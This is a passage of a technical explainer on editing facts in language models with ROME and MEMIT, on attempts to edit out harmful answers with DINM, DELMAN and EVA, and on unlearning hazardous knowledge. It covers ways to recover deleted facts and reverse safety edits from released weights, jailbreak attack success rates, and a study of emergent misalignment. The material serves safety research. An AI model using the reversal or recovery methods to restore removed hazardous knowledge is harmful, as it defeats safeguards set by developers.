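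To find the new value, the editor keeps all the weights fixed, replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. ROME adds a KL penalty on changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the model's predictions about where the tower is but not about what it is.

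The editor then needs new weights that return the new value for this key and change the output for other keys as little as possible. ROME meets the first condition exactly. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that exact conditions for thousands of facts would probably conflict or badly damage the model. MEMIT therefore minimises the total squared error instead.

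### The closed-form edit

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, start by assuming that pretraining has already made W the best least-squares fit between the old keys K₀ and the old values M₀. Such a fit satisfies

W K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should be the best fit to the old pairs and the new pairs, K and M, taken together:

W′ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K Kᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M Kᵀ

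Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the old values, which nobody knows, and leaves

(W′ − W)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K Kᵀ) = (M − W K) Kᵀ

Solving for W′ gives the edit:

W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

W and W′ are the layer's second matrix before and after the edit. Each column of K is the key of one new fact, and the matching column of M is the value it should retrieve. R = M − W K is the difference between these target values and the ones the layer returns before the edit. C = K₀K₀ᵀ measures how strongly the old keys lie along each direction. The superscript ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse.

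The old keys are also unknown, but the formula needs only C, which the editor estimates as λ times the average of k kᵀ over keys k sampled from ordinary text. λ sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones, and Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value. Pretraining minimises the loss on the next token, so the starting assumption that it minimises each layer's squared error is a convenience.

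A layer with two-dimensional keys and values illustrates the formula. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The new fact has key (0, 1) and target value (1, 0), and C is diag(9, 1), the matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The layer currently returns (0, 1) for this key, so the residual is (1, −1). K Kᵀ is diag(0, 1), the sum C + K Kᵀ is diag(9, 2), and its inverse is diag(1/9, 1/2). The formula gives W′ the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5).

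For the key (0, 1), the edited layer returns (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the target. For the unrelated key (1, 0), it still returns (1, 0).

### How C trades strength against side effects

With one new key k, the edit moves the layer's output a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way to the target, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the example s is 1, so the output moves halfway. If the old keys used the second direction as heavily as the first, C would be diag(9, 9), s would be 1/9, and the edited output would be (0.1, 0.9), hardly different from before. If they almost never used it, so that its entry in C were 0.1, the output would be about (0.91, 0.09). Raising λ scales up all of C and so weakens every edit.

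C also affects how much an edit changes the outputs for other keys. The 9 in C had no influence on the first edit because the key (0, 1) has no component in the first direction, but a key of (1, 1) has components in both. With C = diag(9, 1), editing at that key would shift the output for (1, 0) by 5 percent of the residual and the output for (0, 1) by 47 percent. With C = diag(1, 1), both would shift by 33 percent. The formula therefore concentrates the damage in directions that the sampled text seldom uses, which protects common knowledge better than rare knowledge.

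ROME uses C only to set the direction of its update, so in the first example the edited layer would return exactly (1, 0), the full target. However, ROME also has a larger effect on similar keys. The original layer returns (0.5, 1) for the key (0.5, 1). MEMIT's formula changes that output to (1, 0.5), and ROME's changes it to (1.5, 0), twice as far.

Partial edits are also normal at realistic sizes. The average of s over the keys used to estimate C equals the number of entries in a key divided by λ. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so with λ at 15,000 the average is about 1.1, and an ordinary key would move roughly halfway.

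MEMIT makes up for this by spreading the edit over several layers. It sets the target at the last layer of the range. In GPT-J, the change to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap to that target, the change to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, where the change is meant to close all that is left. The editor reruns the model after changing each layer, so later changes can correct for earlier shortfalls. If each change achieved only half its share, and the contributions passed up the residual stream unchanged, together they would close 77 percent of the gap.

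Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time, and 89.7 percent of the time when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. After ROME was applied to the same facts one after another, the model gave the new answer 21.0 percent of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9 percent. Recent work such as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative method of its kind. However, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) warns that large numbers of edits damage what the model knew before.

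None of these scores measures whether "Seattle" is still in the model. The formula changes what one or a few layers return for one key. It does not constrain other layers, or other keys that might lead to the same fact.

### Recovering deleted facts

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and MEMIT to delete single facts from GPT-J by training it towards an empty reply. They chose only facts that the model could state beforehand, then tried to recover the deleted answers. They counted an attempt as successful if the deleted answer was among 20 candidates, reasoning that a short list can already do harm. A phone number, for example, is hardly private if it is one of ten candidates.

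By conventional measures, the deletions with ROME had worked, and accuracy on random other facts fell by less than one percentage point. The researchers still recovered 38 percent of the deleted answers with access to the model's internal states, and 29 percent with access only to its outputs. The highest recovery rate was 89 percent, from the internal states after deletions with MEMIT on zsRE.

Twenty guesses can include the right answer by luck, especially when the question has few plausible answers, such as a country or a language, and the success rates do not correct for this. In the same experiments, the researchers recovered the right answer 18 percent of the time with a single guess, which is harder to attribute to luck.

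The usual form of editing, which replaces a true answer with a false one, did no better at erasing the original. When Patil and colleagues used ROME this way on CounterFact, a set of facts paired with false alternatives, the candidates drawn from the model's internal states included the true answer in over 99 percent of cases. On zsRE, they included it in between 21 and 45 percent, depending on the test. The output-only test recovered the true answer in 20 percent of cases on CounterFact and 10 percent on zsRE. An edit can therefore hide a fact fairly well from users of a chat service but hardly at all from someone who has the weights.

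Patil and colleagues also tried to improve the deletion. Their best method extended the edit to the model's internal states by making its intermediate predictions as uncertain as possible. With ROME on CounterFact, recovery from the internal states fell from 38 to 2.4 percent, but recovery from outputs alone stayed at 28 percent. More forceful editing also reduced recovery from outputs, but it lowered accuracy on closely related facts by 27.8 percentage points. They found no defence that worked against every test.

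They recovered more deleted facts from models edited with MEMIT than from models edited with ROME. Spreading an edit over several layers may make the old fact easier to recover, but MEMIT's deletions were also weaker to begin with, as one would expect from a least-squares compromise. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

### When the original answer comes back

An edited model can also return to its old answer in ordinary use if certain text comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They tested seven editing methods on three models with about 8 to 14 billion parameters, adding one of three kinds of context before the question.

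In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ROME and MEMIT edits to facts from CounterFact scored 100 percent without the added text. With that text, the original answer became more probable than the new one in 38 to 64 percent of cases for ROME and 37 to 55 percent for MEMIT, depending on the kind of context. For AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect other knowledge, the range was 36 to 74 percent.

The researchers built the test set by editing models with ROME, MEMIT and another method and keeping only the cases in which the original answer came back. These rates therefore measure how often a reversion, once found, also occurs with other models and editing methods. The share of all edits that can revert is probably lower.

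It is also less clear than it seems that the old answer came from the weights, because the added text always mentioned that answer, and language models readily repeat what they have just read. Xie and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information separately, in late layers. Switching these heads off in the ROME-edited Llama lowered the average probability of the original answer from 57 to 36 percent and raised that of the new one from 16 to 21 percent. The heads therefore contribute, but attention heads normally move information from earlier text, so the result fits copying as well as recall. The study is strong evidence that edits are fragile, but weaker evidence that the old fact survives.

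### One mask for many edits

A later experiment avoids the problem of copying. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a mask, meaning a fixed set of positions in an edited weight matrix that would undo edits when set to zero. For each combination of editing method and model, they trained one mask on thousands of edits, then applied it to edits of other facts. They counted a reversal as successful if the original answer became more probable than the edited one.

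| Method | Model | Weights masked in the edited layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top answer as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The paper gives this as over 70 percent of unseen edits, which slightly overstates the Qwen results. Before masking, the original answer was the more probable one in at most 7 percent of training cases.

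The same mask works for every fact and can only switch weights off, so it can't contain the answers to particular questions. When the original answer returns for a fact that wasn't used to train the mask, the information must come from weights that the edit left in place, which means the edit suppressed the fact without removing it.

Holmov and colleagues propose that the edit suppresses the original fact by producing a stronger signal. In GPT-2 XL, the original model gave the true answer an average probability of 0.045, whereas the model edited with ROME gave the false one 0.87. At the edited layer, the MLP pushed towards the answer about 35 times as strongly as it had before the edit. Attention in later layers then surged, carrying this signal to the output, and masking removed the surge. The later MLPs behaved much as they did for unedited facts.

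The researchers also ran ROME with the mask already in place, and the share of successful edits fell from 98 to 38 percent. The drop shows that most edits depend on a shared set of positions. Their conclusion that edits need the masked weights to succeed is too strong, because more than a third succeeded without them.

Suppression would also explain why edits spread so poorly to related questions. If a model had replaced a fact, it should use the new one when reasoning. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for malicious edits, found that Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to every edited question after editing with ROME. But when questions required combining several facts, it got only 21 percent right, compared with 16 percent before the edit. This fits the suppression account but doesn't prove it, because combining facts is hard for a model of this size even without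 an edit.

### Whether edits can be reversed

Mao and colleagues write that edits to a model's parameters persist and are hard to revert without access to the original model. This seems to contradict the mask experiment, and part of the disagreement comes from the word "revert".

Mao and colleagues are right that restoring the exact weights requires the original model or a record of the change. Someone who has the matrix that the editor added, for example, can subtract it. The masked models only approximated the originals, giving a different top answer in 22 to 40 percent of cases. Training the masks also used the original models' answers and output probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show what someone could do without ever having had access to the original.

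Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. Their method uses only the edited weights, with no information about the edited fact and no further training. It filters out the most prominent components of the edited matrix, relying on the edit being among them. For single edits with ROME, it restored the original next token in up to 94 percent of cases in GPT2-XL, 80 percent in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-J, the KL divergence from the original model's next-token distribution on the edited prompts fell from 11.6 to 0.2, so the filtering restored nearly the whole distribution as well as the top answer.

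Removing the edit was easier than restoring the old answer. In Llama, at the best setting, the edited answer survived in only about 6 percent of cases, and in about 14 percent the model gave neither the old answer nor the new one. In these cases, the edit may have erased some of the original answers, or the filtering may have damaged them.

MEMIT edits were harder to reverse. At most 55 percent of single edits were reversed in Qwen and 75 percent in Mistral-7B. After a batch of 1,000 edits, at most 47 percent were reversed in Qwen, 67 percent in Mistral and 59 percent in GPT-J. AlphaEdit keeps its changes away from directions that existing knowledge uses, which makes the changes less prominent. Up to 81 percent of its single edits were reversed in GPT2-XL and 64 percent in Llama. All these figures are the best over a range of filter strengths. Someone without the original model would have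 to choose the strength without checking the answers, and would probably do somewhat worse.

The direct conflict is therefore only over whether someone without the original can get most of the old answers back, and the measurements support Youssef and colleagues. In their main text, Mao and colleagues report reversal tests only for edits made by adding text to the prompt, which don't change the weights, so no comparable experiment supports their claim about parameter edits. Their claim fits the results better for MEMIT in Qwen2.5-7B, where reversal failed about half the time. The two studies that succeeded in reversing edits are not fully independent, since Paul Youssef and Christin Seifert co-wrote both, but they use different methods and reach similar rates.

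Reversibility helps a developer repair a model that someone else has tampered with, but it also means that if a developer edits out a dangerous fact and then publishes the weights, anyone who downloads the model can attempt to restore that fact. All of these experiments used short, harmless facts, mostly with answers of one or a few tokens. Instructions for something dangerous consist of many connected facts, and a developer would have to find and change enough of them to make the rest useless.

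## Editing a model to stop harmful answers

ROME and MEMIT change what a model returns for one subject, such as the Space Needle. A harmful request often has no such subject. A jailbreak prompt can surround its question with several sentences of role-play, and the harm in an answer usually comes from its overall meaning rather than from one name. DINM therefore ignores the subject and edits the layer where safe and unsafe answers differ most. DELMAN and its successor EVA keep MEMIT's formula but use a harmful word in the request as the subject. All three greatly reduced harmful answers in their designers' tests. A later study found that many of the "safe" answers from models edited with DINM can be meaningless repetition. There is also little evidence that any of these edits removes harmful material from the model.

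### How DINM works

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM). The method needs a single example, consisting of an adversarial request, an unsafe answer and a safe answer.

The editor runs the model on both answers and compares the residual stream after every layer. The layer to edit is the one where the two states lie furthest apart:

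ℓ* = the layer ℓ that maximises ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

Within that layer, DINM changes only the MLP's second matrix, the same kind of matrix that ROME and MEMIT edit. It has no closed formula for the change. Instead, the editor freezes all the other weights and takes ten steps of gradient descent on the loss

L = 0.1 × L_edit + L_keep

L_edit = −ln P(safe answer | X + S)

L_keep = KL(P_edited(· | q + S) ‖ P_original(· | q + S))

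Here q is a harmless request, and S is a short instruction that DINM adds to the end of every request, during and after the edit. L_edit falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. L_keep penalises any change in the model's predictions on q.

The paper calls the chosen layer the "toxic layer", a name that may overstate what the search finds. In Mistral-7B, the search picked the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 test examples. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it picked layer 29 for 1,147 of them and layer 30 or 32 for the rest. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the distance between the hidden states of two different texts tends to grow with depth regardless of topic, and the search may mostly be detecting that growth.

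The choice of layer matters. Editing Mistral's last layer produced safe answers to 96.6 percent of test requests on average, compared with 77.6 percent for layer 31, 76.7 percent for layer 15 and 67.9 percent for layer 1. The researchers also compare their search with a randomly selected layer, but the figures they give for that layer in Mistral are those for layer 1, the worst of the three alternatives.

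### Results on SafeEdit

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also built the SafeEdit benchmark. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, such as illegal activities, privacy and bias, and the researchers combined them with 48 attack prompts. They used each of the 1,350 test requests to edit a fresh copy of the model, then tested that copy on four variations: the question alone, the same question with another attack prompt, another question with the same attack prompt, and a new question with a new attack prompt. The generalised defence rate is the average share of safe answers across these four. To identify safe answers, the researchers used a classifier they had trained on hand-labelled answers, which was about 97 percent accurate.

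DINM raised the generalised defence rate from 43.5 to 86.7 percent in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47.3 to 96.8 percent in Mistral-7B. FT-L, which fine-tunes one layer that causal tracing links to facts, reached 74.0 and 57.4 percent respectively. In LLaMA2, the gap between the two methods was largest on new questions with new attack prompts, where FT-L gave safe answers to 38.8 percent and DINM to 77.5 percent. Editing with an example from one category also protected against the other eight categories, which suggests that the edit makes the model refuse more generally instead of correcting one subject.

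That general tendency to refuse made the models worse at answering factual questions and summarising text. Mistral's accuracy on factual questions fell from 51.2 to 47.5 percent, and its summarisation score fell from 16.4 to 13.0. LLaMA2's losses were smaller, from 55.2 to 53.4 percent on factual questions and from 22.3 to 20.2 in summarisation. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models typically responded with an apology and a statement that they had no opinions.

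These scores come from an edit with one particular example. When the researchers edited Mistral with each of two other examples, its accuracy on factual questions fell to 44.6 and 36.6 percent. The main results therefore show the smallest of the three losses.

*Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) also criticises DINM and similar editors for preserving general ability poorly. Its method, ToxEdit, checks the model's hidden states for signs of toxicity and sends the input through an edited MLP if it finds them, or through the original MLP if it doesn't. This should leave harmless requests unaffected, but the original weights remain in the model, so ToxEdit can only suppress harmful answers.

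### How much the added instruction contributes

The instruction S is part of DINM, but it is text, not a change to the weights. The researchers tested each part alone. The table gives two percentages of safe answers. The first is an average over the request used for the edit and its four variations, and the second covers only new questions with new attack prompts.

| | LLaMA2, all five | LLaMA2, new question and attack | Mistral, all five | Mistral, new question and attack |
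|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7 | 21.2 | 46.1 | 48.7 |
| Instruction only | 64.8 | 55.3 | 71.6 | 74.8 |
| Edit only | 81.7 | 52.2 | 80.3 | 60.6 |
| Both | 88.6 | 77.5 | 96.6 | 93.6 |

The edit contributes more than the instruction on the overall average. But on new questions with new attack prompts, which come closest to what a deployed model would face, the instruction alone did better than the edit alone in both models. Much of DINM's success at generalising therefore comes from the instruction, a sentence of text that, like a filter, protects only services that use it.

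Removing the KL term, by contrast, made little difference. The average defence rate rose by about one percentage point in both models, while accuracy on factual questions rose from 53.4 to 54.8 percent in LLaMA2 and fell from 47.5 to 46.1 percent in Mistral.

### Comparison with SFT and DPO

The researchers compared DINM with ordinary training (SFT and DPO) on a separate test set, running DINM three times with a different example each time. In Mistral, DINM averaged 97.1 percent safe answers, DPO 93.7 percent and SFT 87.5 percent. In LLaMA2, DPO reached 84.2 percent and SFT 81.3 percent. The paper's main table gives DINM 92.2 percent in LLaMA2, but the three runs in the appendix (84.3, 87.5 and 92.8 percent) average 88.2. DINM's worst run there was about level with DPO, which is still a good result for ten training steps on one example, given that SFT and DPO had a training set of 4,050.

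The results on general ability look even more favourable to DINM, at least for Mistral. Its accuracy on factual questions fell from 51.2 percent to 10.3 after SFT and 6.1 after DPO, but only to 42.9 after DINM. The severe drops after SFT and DPO suggest that the training was badly suited to the model. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model, and its training examples were adversarial requests with safe answers, so it may have learned to refuse almost everything. LLaMA2, which was already a chat model, scored 54.6 percent after SFT, 50.1 after DPO and 51.6 after DINM. The Mistral result is therefore weak evidence about preference training that includes harmless requests.

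### Whether DINM erases what DPO bypasses

Lee and colleagues found that DPO leaves a model's toxic value vectors in place, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that DINM partly erases the toxic region. Like Lee and colleagues, they trained a probe on toxic online comments to find a direction for toxicity, then measured how closely the columns of Mistral's edited matrix pointed in that direction. SFT and DPO hardly changed this measure but strongly shifted the activations that feed into the matrix. DINM left those activations unchanged and reduced the matrix's measured toxicity by 2.72 percent.

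DINM produces no shift because it changes only one matrix, and everything the model computes before that matrix stays the same for a given text. The 2.72 percent reduction is therefore the only evidence of erasure, and over 97 percent of the measured toxicity remains.

The comparison is also uneven because DINM changes only the matrix that the researchers measured, while SFT and DPO can change weights throughout the network. The probe was trained on abusive comments, but SafeEdit includes subjects such as fraud, where a harmful answer can be polite.

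The position of the edit is another reason for doubt. In Mistral, DINM changes only the last layer, so the 31 layers before it process a harmful request exactly as they did in the original model. The edit can change which token the model outputs, but it cannot remove any knowledge of the subject stored in those earlier layers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism is hypothetical, and they report no test of whether further training or masking would bring the harmful answers back. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, omits this caveat and describes the analysis as demonstrating that DINM reduces toxicity through permanent parameter adjustments. DPO's changes to the weights are just as permanent, in the sense that they stay until someone changes the weights again.

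### Mapping harmful words to a refusal

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the factual editors to harmful requests. GPT-4 picks out the word or phrase that makes each request harmful, and the editor treats it as it would the subject of a fact. GPT-4 also writes five sentences containing the word or phrase. The editor runs the model on these sentences and averages the keys for that word or phrase, as ROME and MEMIT do for the name of a landmark.

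The next step is to find a value that leads to a refusal. As with facts, the editor adjusts a trial vector v, this time to minimise

L(v) = −ln P_v(refusal | request) + 0.0625 × KL(P_v(· | neutral question) ‖ P(· | neutral question))

P is the model's original distribution, and P_v is its distribution when v replaces the layer's output. The KL term is meant to preserve the model's ordinary answer to the neutral question of what the word refers to, such as "What is a bomb?" MEMIT's closed-form edit then writes the new keys and values into layers 7 and 8. The whole edit maps 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to the same one-sentence refusal.

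The method assumes that an attack can change the text around a harmful idea but must still activate the idea. As support, Wang, Weng and colleagues plotted the keys of harmful words from different categories and datasets and found that they overlapped a good deal. Edits for a single category also reduced harmful answers in several others. This reduction across categories is the better evidence, because the plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, which can hide differences between groups.

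Wang, Qiu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DELMAN, extended the method to more models and to images, and called it EVA. They tested it with three automated attacks on four sets of harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of 10. For the column on new attacks, the researchers regenerated the attack prompts directly against the edited model.

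| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, new attacks | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 6.77 | 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.89 | 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.93 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.79 | 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4 | 1.2 | 11.3 | 8.82 | 8.48 |

The column for new attacks is the fairest measure, since a real attacker would target the edited model. Qwen's figure in that column is about nine times its figure for the old attack prompts. The edited Mistral also gave harmful answers to 28 percent of requests in one combination of attack and request set, which the averages don't show. The reductions are still large, and they are better evidence than DINM's results, which come from a fixed collection of attack prompts.

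EVA causes a modest loss of ability. The paper calls the loss negligible, which is generous, because the MT-Bench score fell in four of the five models. Other defences did worse on Vicuna. LED, which fine-tunes selected layers, let 8.8 percent of attacks succeed and cut the MT-Bench score to 3.70. Circuit breakers, a training method that acts on a model's internal representations, let 7.3 percent succeed and cut the score to 5.25. None of the utility tests in either paper focuses on harmless requests that contain the edited words, where one would expect this kind of edit to cause the most trouble.

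### What the edit teaches the model

Wang, Qiu and colleagues tried replacing the standard refusal with refusals that explained, for each request, why the model would not help. One of the three attacks succeeded 54.5 percent of the time on the unedited Llama-3.1. The specific refusals reduced this rate only to 21.3 percent, while the single standard refusal reduced it to 0.8 percent. The researchers suggest that an edit to a few layers has too little capacity to produce many different answers. If so, the edit roughly maps many harmful keys to one sentence.

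Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They used a much weaker model, Llama-2-7B, instead of GPT-4o to choose the harmful words. The two models agreed on only 54.5 percent of the words, yet the attack success rate on the edited model was still 1.8 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o's choices. But the MT-Bench score dropped from 6.31 to 5.39. The edit apparently works with many words, but badly chosen ones trigger it in ordinary conversation.

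Editing the wrong image token can severely damage a model's general image understanding. An image enters the model as a long series of tokens, and EVA edits the key of only one, chosen by the attention weight between it and the harmful word. In the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut the success rate of one kind of image attack from 51 to 0 percent and lowered a general image-understanding score only from 56.9 to 55.5. Editing a randomly chosen token also cut the attack success rate to 0 percent, but the general score fell to 10.4. An attack success rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that a defence is good, because a model that no longer works properly can also reach it.

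DELMAN and EVA redirect the activity that a harmful word sets off. Their edits leave later layers unchanged and are not designed to remove harmful knowledge. The edits may also be reversible, since they use MEMIT's formula and Holmov and colleagues reversed most MEMIT edits with a single mask. The edits they reversed concerned facts, however, and edits that produce refusals might behave differently. The new attacks on EVA changed only the prompts, so they did not test what someone with access to the weights could recover.

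### When broken text counts as safe

Wang, Zhang and colleagues noticed that models edited with DINM often repeated the same sentence. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how common this was by editing six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DINM and with FT-M, which fine-tunes part of the model on safe answers. Some edited models responded to harmful requests by repeating a single word. Safety classifiers generally label such text safe because it contains nothing harmful. The researchers call this pseudo-detoxification.

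In a test of six models with 50 harmful requests, DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers. But Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B then produced almost nothing but repetition, and only Qwen2-7B still gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. The repetition detector flagged only extreme cases, such as answers dominated by one token, so it probably missed milder damage.

The learning rate makes this result look worse for Mistral than it otherwise would. Dong and colleagues used the same rate for every model in this test. DINM's designers used that rate for LLaMA2, but it is 50 times the one they used for Mistral, and a higher learning rate changes the model more drastically.

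However, Dong and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of steps. In Mistral, gentler edits reduced unsafe answers only partly, and repetition rose as unsafe answers fell. Most of the other models showed the same trade-off. Lowering the learning rate therefore limits the damage but also weakens the defence. For their remaining experiments, they tuned the settings separately and counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. SafeEdit's defence rate does not count repetitive answers as failures, so some of the safe answers credited to DINM may be repetitive.

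### Several behaviours and several languages

DINM's original tests reset the model after every edit, but a developer would need to keep earlier edits while adding new ones. Dong and colleagues edited each model for ten harmful requests, one at a time, and tested it on all ten at every stage. If the edits worked well together, failures should have fallen steadily.

They did so only in Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, the accumulated edits caused severe repetition. Ministral-8B kept producing normal text, but the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. Even Qwen2-7B, the most robust model in the earlier test, got worse after more than eight edits. The researchers tried only one order of edits, so the exact number means little, but a developer would want to prevent far more than ten harmful behaviours.

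Wang, Weng and colleagues report a better result for DELMAN. They applied four successive edits, each for a different category of harm, and the overall attack success rate fell after each one without any loss of earlier gains. MEMIT's formula may well combine edits better than repeated fine-tuning of one layer, since it was designed for thousands of edits. But this test used Llama-2-7B, the one model in which DINM's edits also accumulated well, and DELMAN's designers call for deeper analysis of how stable repeated edits are.

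Editing also works less reliably in some languages than in others. Dong and colleagues translated 100 test items from English into eight other languages and first tested each model in the language used to edit it. DINM worked consistently across languages only in Qwen2-7B. In other models, its effect was much weaker, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and in some languages it made Ministral less safe. FT-M was generally weaker than DINM.

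The researchers then edited the models in English and tested them in the other languages. The protection mostly failed to carry over, and Qwen2-7B under DINM was again the main exception. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, both translated the text and judged its safety, so errors in languages such as Bengali could have affected the exact figures. Such errors less easily explain why Qwen2-7B differed from the other models, because the translations and judge were the same for all of them.

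### Trying to edit out a disposition

DINM, DELMAN and EVA all start from particular harmful requests, but some misbehaviour is not tied to any kind of request. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as reckless medical advice, also makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether editing the weights afterwards could remove this broader tendency from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

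Nadaf first looked for the disposition in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations between the two runs gave a small set of directions in the residual stream, which the paper calls a persona subspace. Adding these directions to the original model's activations caused up to 45.4 percent of its answers to be misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

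Three weight edits based on them nevertheless failed:

- One was meant to remove the disposition while preserving the model's ability to portray a bad character. The ability declined at least as much as the disposition.
- Another subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. This component was only 0.3 percent of the total change, and removing it produced no reliable improvement in any of three misaligned models.
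- The last cleared the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf added the directions back to the activations, misalignment reappeared at the same strength as in the unedited model. About 97 percent of the persona signal extracted afresh from the edited model lay within the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

It may still be possible to edit out the disposition despite these failures. All three edits acted on the same set of weight directions, which overlapped with the direction of misalignment about as much as expected by chance. Fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in a different set, which Nadaf has not yet tried editing after training. The results also come from a single model, and they are based on the probabilities it assigned to prewritten good and bad answers rather than on answers it wrote itself.

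Removing the persona directions during fine-tuning worked much better than removing them afterwards. When Nadaf removed them from the model's activations at every training step, 0.0 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 percent after normal fine-tuning and 27.5 percent when random directions were removed. The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the method may have blocked more than broad misalignment. Removing the persona directions only while an already misaligned model was generating answers eliminated about 36 percent of the misalignment.

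## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Model editing needs a specific target, such as one fact about the Space Needle or one harmful word, but knowledge of how to make a biological weapon has no single target. Unlearning therefore starts from a body of text, called the forget set, and trains the model over many steps until it can no longer use what the text contains. A retain set of text on other subjects limits the damage to the model's other abilities. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would remove its influence completely, but this is usually too expensive.

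Common unlearning methods lower scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered most of what seemed to have been removed. The same recovery test retrieves much less after some newer methods.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Pretraining lowers the loss −ln P(y | x), and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

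L_GA = E[ln P(y | x)]

At each step, gradient ascent lowers the logit of the next token in the forget text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push therefore grows as the token becomes less likely, from 0.40 at a probability of 0.60 to 0.98 at 0.02, whereas in SFT the push on an unwanted token shrinks. The loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it indefinitely.

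The logits of all other tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities. Most of the freed probability therefore goes to tokens that were already likely, whether or not they make sense. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, the model's general ability quickly fell to zero and its answers became gibberish. Many developers add an ordinary training loss on the retain set, a combination called gradient difference. In these tests, it also improved at first and then deteriorated sharply.

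### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO without the chosen answer. Each text in the forget set serves as a rejected answer:

L_NPO = −(2/β) × ln σ(−β ln(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)))

P_ref is the model before unlearning. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

w = 2P^β / (P^β + P_ref^β)

At the start, P equals P_ref and w is 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. As P falls, w shrinks and the updates get smaller. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

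At β = 0.1, a common setting, NPO slows the push on the output distribution only gently. When P has dropped to a thousandth of its original value, w is still 0.67, and it reaches 0.18 only when P has dropped to a ten-billionth. The loss also doesn't define a sensible place to stop, because it is lowest at P = 0, whereas a model that had never seen the text would still give it some probability.

### Representation misdirection

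Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead of targeting its output probabilities. Its loss applies at one chosen layer:

L_RMU = E_forget[‖h(t) − c·u‖²] + α × E_retain[‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

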